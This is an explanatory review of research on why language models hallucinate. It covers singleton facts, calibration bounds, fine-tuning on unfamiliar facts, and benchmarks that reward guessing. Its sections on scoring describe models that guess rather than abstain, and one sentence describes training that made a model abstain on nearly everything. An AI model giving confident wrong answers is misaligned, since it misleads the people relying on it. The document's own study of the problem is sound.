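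Deduplication would probably do little to remove Edison's light bulb story from training data, because it removes copied passages and people retell the story in their own words. Even for copies, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that no method finds every duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of text.

### What cleaning can achieve

The summarisation results show that developers can prevent many errors if they can identify the examples that cause them. However, *CaPE* (2021) describes a strict filter that cut XSum from 204,017 examples to 50,270, and warns that the discarded examples may have contained useful knowledge.

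A less laborious method drops the training examples that a model predicts least well, on the theory that these are more likely to be faulty. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports that models still hallucinated significantly on five datasets after this filtering. The method seems especially unsuited to popular myths, because a claim that is repeated often is easy to predict. Finding such a myth requires a person or system that already has the right answer. Deleting every false claim would still leave novels, jokes and accounts of other people's beliefs, which a model can reproduce as fact.

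Removing every false statement from the training text would not prevent all errors either. Krestnikov trained some models on correct solutions only. A model with 86 million weights put 99.7% of the probability on the correct answer, measured against a list of possible wrong ones. A model with 3.5 million weights put only 64.1% on the correct answer, and the rest went to wrong answers that had never appeared in its training text. The smaller model had no false statements to copy, so its errors must have come from what it failed to learn. Larger models mostly avoided the problem in arithmetic, where thousands of problems teach the same few rules, but a person's date of birth follows no such rule, and the training text may mention it only once.

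## A researcher's birthday: facts that are missing or rare

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

The three answers are what we would expect if the birthday were missing from the model's training text, since a program that picked dates at random would give three different ones 99% of the time. This isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek has not released that text and the date could be in it. Researchers have a more detailed theory of missing facts than of any other proposed cause, and its standard example is a birthday.

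### From judging statements to writing them

A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, meaning that no pattern in the rest of the text reveals it. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues explain that, given enough photos of pets, a program can learn to label each one "cat" or "dog", but no number of photos will teach it to label a new one with the pet's birthday.

A model could still avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", or by only repeating sentences from an error-free training set. But neither model would match the probabilities of text in general, which is the aim of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that a model that comes close to this aim must write false statements at a certain rate. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

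Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones, with "I don't know" among them. Half the items in the judging test come from real text, which the proof assumes is all true, and the other half are random picks from E. The model takes this test without any extra training. If it would write a statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, that counts as judging the statement valid. The theorem then relates the two error rates:

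err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_judge is the share of test items the model misjudges. The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately.

Suppose first that the model judges a false statement valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes this one with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.

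Now suppose the model classifies some true statements as invalid, and these make up a share b of real text, and so b/2 of the test. If the model's probabilities match real text, a share b of its output also falls below the threshold. At most |V| of the statements below the threshold can be valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of b must be false statements. The term δ covers any mismatch between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the corresponding share of real text.

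The birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about a person and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know". Each date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model misclassifies all the true items, which are half the test. The mismatch is zero, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

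The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always abstains. If real text always gives the date, such a model has a δ of 1, and the bound falls below zero. The bound is therefore useful for real models only if their δ is small, which is a weak form of *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain.

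Pretraining should keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions support this. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

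The proof holds whether or not a model writes one word at a time, and whatever the design of its network. So a model could make these errors even if it had none of the faults in generation that surveys list.

The theorem also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in steps, spells the word out and correctly counts one. Reasoning helps there because the question contains everything needed to answer it, but it can't supply a birthday that was missing from the model's training data.

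### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many facts a model is missing, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has left out. If 20% of the items in a large random sample appear exactly once, about 20% of further draws will be items that the sample doesn't contain.

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are singletons, meaning the text gives that person's birthday only once. By Turing's estimate, about a fifth of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays the text never gave. If users ask about people in the same proportions, a calibrated model will have to guess on about a fifth of the questions, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong.

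The exact result in the 2025 paper allows for questions and abstentions, which the 2023 version did not. With s for the share of singletons, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the number of wrong answers to each question, it says that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%, so a calibrated model errs on at least 18% of questions. With only a million mentions, the third term grows to about 12% and the lower bound on the error rate drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

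The errors in the proof concern people the model has never read about, not facts it has read once. The singletons serve only to estimate how many unseen people there are, so the bound would still apply to a calibrated model that remembered every singleton perfectly.

The theorem gives different bounds for different kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". If half of all such posts were singletons, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

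The singleton result doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. People list articles and books on web pages, CVs and library servers, so few of them should be singletons. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three chatbots gave three wrong titles and three wrong years. The researchers plausibly attribute such errors to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

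The theorem also assumes that the question contains no clue to the answer. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for birthplaces, because a surname can suggest a country.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the 2023 result, points out another limitation of Kalai and Vempala's framework, which has no notion of truth apart from the source of the training text. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This hardly matters for birthdays, since a guessed date is nearly always false.

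### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton result by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that predict each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) from the item before it. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

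The increase was roughly linear but only half as steep as the increase in the share of singletons. This is consistent with the theorem because calibration also worsened, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. These models can also combine parts of two true records into a false one, so part of the increase may come from their design.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, each with details such as a birth date, hometown, college and job. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. They also tested the theorem's other term by making one model less calibrated. Late in its training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each. Calibration worsened, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

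That figure comes from T5-Small, a model whose design differs from that of most current chatbots. In two models from the GPT-2 family, which are closer in design, late repetition increased hallucination, early repetition reduced it by 8–10%, and doing both made little difference.

The remedy would also do little for someone who wants to know Kalai's birthday. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote without being asked a question. Repeating some biographies probably makes a model write more often about those people, whom it knows well. They compare this risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that Anthropic altered so that it kept mentioning the bridge. On direct questions, the model's accuracy stayed roughly at its level before the repetition, while a model trained normally kept improving.

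The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination, at least in small models with artificial data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so a test by less sympathetic researchers would be useful.

### Facts a model has seen but not learned

Turing's method estimates how many facts the training text lacks. A model can also fail to learn facts that the text contains. Hron, Culp and colleagues measured how often this happens (*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, 2024). They trained models of up to 1.6 billion weights from scratch on a *knowledge graph*, a database in which each entry links a subject to an object, such as an album to one of its tracks. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, and the researchers knew exactly what every model had seen.

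For a given amount of data, larger models and longer training led to fewer errors. But for a given model size and length of training, more data led to more errors, even on facts the model had trained on. More data usually improves a model's predictions on ordinary text, because such text repeats the same facts and grammar in many forms. In this database, each new entry was mostly another fact to memorise.

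On the smallest dataset, of about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this to about 1.5%, so most of the errors came from random sampling. In the rest, the model ranked a wrong answer first. Even this level of accuracy required at least 20 passes through the data, while developers usually make one or a few, and a model about ten times larger than the standard recipe recommends for that amount of data.

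Models did much worse on facts outside the training set. None got its error rate on them below 50%, and the long training that helped with known facts eventually worsened performance on unseen ones.

Recall of rare facts still depends on model size in recent models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. After accounting for size, release date made no measurable difference to scores, although newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size.

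Li's explanation is that better training can pack a skill, but not an arbitrary fact, into fewer weights. An institution's founding year takes about nine bits to store, and other researchers estimate that models hold two to four bits per weight. By the same reasoning, a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, plus whatever it takes to recognise the person.

Kandpal and others found a similar straight line in 2023 for rare facts in BLOOM, an older family of models. They are better known for finding that models do better on questions when the pretraining text contains more relevant documents. This supports the view that rarity causes errors, but a relevant document often names both the subject of the question and its answer, so more relevant documents can also mean a stronger association between the two names.

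### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers go further and argue that no model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu and others published a proof in 2024, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) restated it in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all possible language models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number answers, so every model is wrong about at least one question.

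The proof is valid, but it shows very little about real errors. It relies on a set of correct answers constructed to contradict every model, and the question a model gets wrong might be one that nobody ever asks.

Mohsin and colleagues add a second theorem, that each model fails on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof mistakenly assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model still fails only once. Assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on fixes the proof. Even then, the errors could be rare, since a model that gets every billionth question wrong on an endless list makes infinitely many errors.

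A third theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever finish. Turing proved that no method can answer this correctly for every program, so any model that always says "yes" or "no" will be wrong infinitely often. But a system that may abstain can avoid wrong answers entirely by running the program for an hour, then saying "yes" if it has finished and "I don't know" otherwise.

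Kalai and colleagues' reply also centers on abstention. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system doesn't hallucinate, but it isn't calibrated. The first proof counts "I don't know" as a failure like any other wrong output, so the disagreement is largely about whether abstention is a form of hallucination. If it isn't, hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and Vempala claim in their title only that *calibrated* models must hallucinate, and developers can give up some calibration after pretraining.

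Real models can abstain on facts they lack, though some rarely do. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species got an answer anyway. The lowest rate was from gpt-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, while the full gpt-5 gave answers for 2.5%. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't measure knowledge, but it does show that a model can abstain on unknown names without being large. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point, noting that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows a little has to estimate whether its answer is right, which is harder.

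### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models often guess when they could abstain because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies out of 10. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4, while a reply with factual errors could score a 5 or 6.

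They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a wrong answer loses L points, a right one gains one point and an abstention scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

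The 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on how such instructions change a model's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. With no mention of scoring, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and gave no answer to 1.5%.

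The model's weights were the same in both runs, so its stored knowledge was too. One added instruction produced 6 percentage points more right answers and 56 points more wrong ones. This is strong evidence that a model's readiness to guess has a large effect on how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't know the true one.

It is weaker evidence about why models tend to guess. Developers choose models and training methods partly by test scores, so the proposed incentive is realistic. But nobody has trained two otherwise identical models, one selected by accuracy and the other by a score that penalizes wrong answers, to see how much the choice of score matters. Telling models about the penalty also doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second experiment, all four leading models scored below zero at stated penalties of both 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every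 question.

### Error rates in 2026

That second experiment, run in February 2026, also gives error rates on SimpleQA for the four models. The researchers tested each model as it was and then with a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

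| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It also made every model less accurate, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy might not adopt it.

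The wrong answers it removed had changed from one attempt to the next, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did. The wrong answers that remained, on between 9% and 20% of all questions, were mostly errors the model made twice. Missing facts explain these repeated errors less well. Some may come from misleading associations, although two guesses can also agree by chance when there are few plausible answers, and each model judged whether its own answers agreed.

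Artificial Analysis, a testing company, has a newer and broader test called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's news report *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

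Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on it and answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong and the other 9% are partial answers or abstentions. Leading models now lack far fewer of the facts that such tests cover.

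Progress on abstention is less even. Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all answers that are not right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 12 in 21, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The model with the most knowledge is therefore not the best at abstaining when it lacks an answer. Gaps in knowledge will remain, because some birthdays have never appeared in any public text.

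## New facts taught in fine-tuning

A developer may try to add facts that a model lacks by fine-tuning it on questions and answers. The model learns these facts slowly, and learning them can make it wrong about facts it knew before, even if every new fact is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on facts that it knew to different degrees.

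### Known and unknown facts

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and were phrased as questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before fine-tuning, the researchers put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

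They called a fact *highly known* if the most probable answer was right all ten times, and *maybe known* if it was right only some of the time. A fact was *weakly known* if only random samples were right, and *unknown* if all 170 answers were wrong. About 36% of the facts were unknown. That label seems fair, even though Calderon and colleagues showed that a model can hold a fact it fails to produce, because the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly even after fine-tuning on other facts.

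Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A simple equation fitted the results well:

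accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, measured accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training sets drawn from a single category show where the losses fall. All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

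| Facts in the training set | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known facts wrong. Stopping training early prevents most of these errors, but the model then fails to learn most of the new facts. Early stopping is therefore useful when a training set contains unfamiliar facts by accident, but of little help to a developer who wants to teach them. Other work also suggests that fine-tuning teaches facts badly. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered up to 80% of questions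 that resembled its training data, but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

### Guessing or overwriting

Several researchers had already suggested that training a model to state facts it lacks teaches it to answer without a basis, which it may then do on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues found some support for this. Their model also got worse at seven kinds of question that were absent from the training set, so learning where places are could make it worse at naming who founded a company.

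This model answered every question both before and after the harmful training, so a greater readiness to answer can't have added errors. For the habit to cause errors here, it would have to be strong enough to stop the model from using what it knew. The rival explanation is that new facts overwrite old ones, or at least interfere with them.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". With half the set relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all test questions, and right answers fell from 43% to 36%. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes. This result fits both explanations, because relabelling removes both the practice in guessing and the new facts.

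In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They first reproduced the effect on newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when they trained only on known facts.

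They then taught the model which countries a set of invented cities were in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million cities with lifelike names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning the identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points. With 10,000 cities, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the researchers made the names more lifelike.

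Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, and each possible answer has a vector u. Learning that new subject j has answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

where η is the size of the training step and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are inside the model. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, whereas an identifier, whose vector has little in common with Milan's, barely affects it.

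This is good evidence against the idea that the model ran out of capacity or learned to ignore its knowledge equally on all questions. But it could still have learned to ignore its knowledge on questions that resemble the new ones, and a question about Milan is more like one about Bergadena than like one about an identifier.

They also penalised the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This result doesn't show whether a bad habit or interference caused the loss either, because the penalty would suppress both. The loss was also smaller with ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies, accuracy on known facts ended only 2.6 points below its starting level.

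### What a wrong answer looks like

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when a model has not learned the answer to a question, it produces a "blind guess", the response that would have scored best on average across all the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

They tested this by training two Llama 2 7B models on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, they were always B or C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C.

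A model fine-tuned on trivia questions, with the unfamiliar ones labelled "I don't know", abstained more often on less familiar test questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to randomly chosen training examples instead, the model's abstentions no longer depended on how familiar the questions were. So the number of "I don't know" labels in the training data matters less than which questions receive them.

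Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the idea to long replies. They split the replies in a real instruction-tuning dataset into claims and tested whether Qwen 3 4B could recall each one. They then removed the factual claims it couldn't recall, which were roughly one-fifth of the total. After training on the edited replies, the model wrote biographies in which 56% of claims had support, compared with 36% after training on the original replies.

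The improvement came mostly from the model writing less. It refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 before. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported ones also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The editing could turn a training reply into a refusal, so the model may also have learned to refuse from those examples.

### Invented people

With real facts, researchers can only estimate what a model knew beforehand. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained models from scratch on biographies of these people, fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

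With one biography per person, the models could recite the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies each, in shuffled order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, showed that with one biography, the model had tied the employer to the preceding details instead of to the person's name. It had learned a shortcut, something like "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". The training text was true and the shortcut predicted it perfectly, but the shortcut failed when a question gave only the name.

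Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to follow learning over time in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Their models first learned how common each attribute was, so their predictions for any person matched the frequencies in the whole population. Performance then stayed flat for a period that grew with the number of people. The models began to learn who had which attributes only after this period.

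The models began to hallucinate at the same time as they became able to recall people they had read about. They made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen, although with less confidence than for familiar people. These errors differ from the ones in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, where a calibrated model guesses a birthday without favouring any date. Here the models' predictions accurately reflected their uncertainty at first, but stopped doing so as the models learned.

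Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones, so early stopping would not have helped. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final drop in accuracy but not the initial collapse. PaLM 2-S lost its known facts later, as it learned the new ones. Zucchet's models were tiny, with 44 million weights outside their token tables, so scale may explain the difference.

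### Lost facts or blocked recall

It matters whether fine-tuning erases old facts or only stops the model from retrieving them. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts about 2,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on facts about others. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as university, concerned new people, the model lost more than half its accuracy on that attribute for the original people.

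They next trained a model on new facts and finished with a small batch of known ones. With a batch of 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. The batch contained none of the tested facts, and it helped even with attributes it left out. Training on one person's university can't restore an erased fact about another's, so much of the knowledge must have survived.

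Dang and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it predicts the next one. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. Keeping the attention outputs close to their earlier values reduced the errors considerably. But on some tests the weight on the name fell further with this constraint, so the loss of weight on the name can't be the whole explanation.

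Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention barely changed in their models, and they reproduced the main pattern in a small network with no attention. Kaplan and colleagues' results also count against attention as the main cause. When they froze the attention weights and trained only the *feed-forward layers*, where much factual knowledge seems to be stored, the model forgot as much as usual. Interference in those layers and a shift of attention away from the name could both occur, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in one model.

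### Reinforcement learning and abstention

Reinforcement learning can change how readily a model answers without teaching it any new facts. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics with a reward for correct answers only, which encourages guessing, as some tests do. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell, in some cases by 80% or more. On factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are, the trained models refused only 1–16% of the time.

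The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for responding "I don't know" to them. The refusal rate on the factual questions rose to 70–99% in three models and to 35% in the smallest. All the training problems were mathematical, so the models had learned something general about when to answer. The change also reduced accuracy somewhat, with Qwen 2.5 7B falling from 55% to 47% on one set of competition problems.

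Kang and colleagues made a model either guess or abstain on unfamiliar questions by changing only the score for abstaining. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model guessed when the score for abstaining was −3 and abstained when it was 0.

Later methods build on this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) takes the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests and applies it in training. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4% with a reward for truthfulness, but rose with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

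The reward for abstaining is easy to get wrong. Many systems sample several replies to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempted answer is wrong, "I don't know" scores above the average. *KARL* (2026) found that this can make a model abstain on nearly everything early in training, before it has learned to answer questions it could get right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstention can avoid severe losses, particularly in larger models.

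Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning does less damage to old knowledge than fine-tuning on supplied answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this mainly to training on the model's own outputs, which stay close to what it already produces. Relying on these outputs also limits what reinforcement learning can teach. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it improved the recall of stored facts but worked poorly when the model rarely produced the right answer before training.

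Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can therefore produce two separate faults. The model can become too ready to answer while keeping its facts. It can also lose access to facts, even in a test where it always answers.

### Data gap, training fault or shortcut

The loss of known facts is a fault of training, because the model could recall those facts before fine-tuning and the new examples were true. A gap in the pretraining data explains only why the new examples were unfamiliar.

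Some of the hallucination may come from a learned shortcut, in which the form of a question triggers a confident answer. Dang and colleagues tested this by varying the wording and meaning of their tasks separately. Training on new facts lowered scores by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. This could happen because the model responds more to the pattern of a question than to the name in it. It could also happen because stored facts interfere with each other when their wording overlaps, so the shortcut is plausible but unproven.

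There is stronger evidence that models learn the new facts as shortcuts. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on plain statements about invented places, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The model then answered every direct question correctly, but only 39% of questions that required combining two of the facts. When they changed "is" to "is not", the model still gave Copperton about the same probability. It had learned that the two names go together, which is enough to answer a direct question as long as the right name is the one that appears most often beside the country's.

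## Toronto as the capital of Canada: words that occur together

The same kind of link could produce a wrong answer when the city mentioned most often with a country is not its capital. The first version of the survey by Huang and colleagues gives the example of a model that names Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada. They write only that the mistake "might arise" from co-occurrence, and they do not name a model that made it or count how often the names appear together.

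The Toronto example comes from Kang and Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), which calls it hypothetical. In the paper's diagram, Canada appears with Toronto 246 times and with Ottawa 19 times. The same counts appear elsewhere in the paper for a real error, in which a model said that someone called Tim Mitchell was born in London (246) instead of Detroit (19). Zhang and colleagues later cited the Toronto answer as an example of what the paper had shown, which treats a hypothetical case as an observed one.

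Since models rarely get capitals wrong, the useful evidence comes from experiments on less familiar facts.

### Which words a model relies on

In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tested which words in a sentence help a model fill in a missing fact. They used BERT and similar models, which learn to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. One test sentence describes Columbus as an Italian explorer and gives his date of birth, but leaves his date of death blank.

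The researchers picked out three sets of words from each sentence. One set determines the answer. Here it is "Columbus" and "died", because a database of facts lists only one date of death for Columbus. Another set is the words nearest the blank, "died" and "was". The last set is the words that co-occur most strongly with the answer, "Columbus" and "explorer". To find these, they calculated

P(w | answer) / P(w)

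for each word w, which compares how often w appears in Wikipedia sentences that contain the answer with how often it appears in general.

They then hid one set at a time and measured how far the right answer dropped in the model's ranking. An answer in place r scored 1/r, or zero below 100th place, so a drop from first to fourth place lowered the score by 0.75. The sets for each sentence were equal in size, and a set of randomly chosen words served as a control. The results below are for one version of BERT, averaged over about 4.8 million tests.

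| Words hidden | Average loss of score | Blanks filled correctly | Correlation with later recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% | – |
| Words that determine the answer | 0.160 | 22.1% | 0.14 |
| Nearest words | 0.411 | 2.7% | −0.16 |
| Words that co-occur most | 0.179 | 19.0% | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.100 | 27.1% | −0.08 |

For the last column, Li and colleagues tested the same facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___." They scored the model on accuracy and on whether it gave the same answer to different wordings. The model later recalled a fact better the more it had relied on the words that determine that fact, and worse the more it had relied on the nearest words. Both relationships are weak, since a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

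The large effect of the nearest words is partly due to grammar. Removing "died" and "was" leaves fewer cues that a date belongs in the blank and makes the row of blanks longer, so even a model that had memorized the date perfectly could do worse. In a short question such as "The capital of Canada is", the words nearest the blank and the words that determine the answer are largely the same, so there is little contrast between them.

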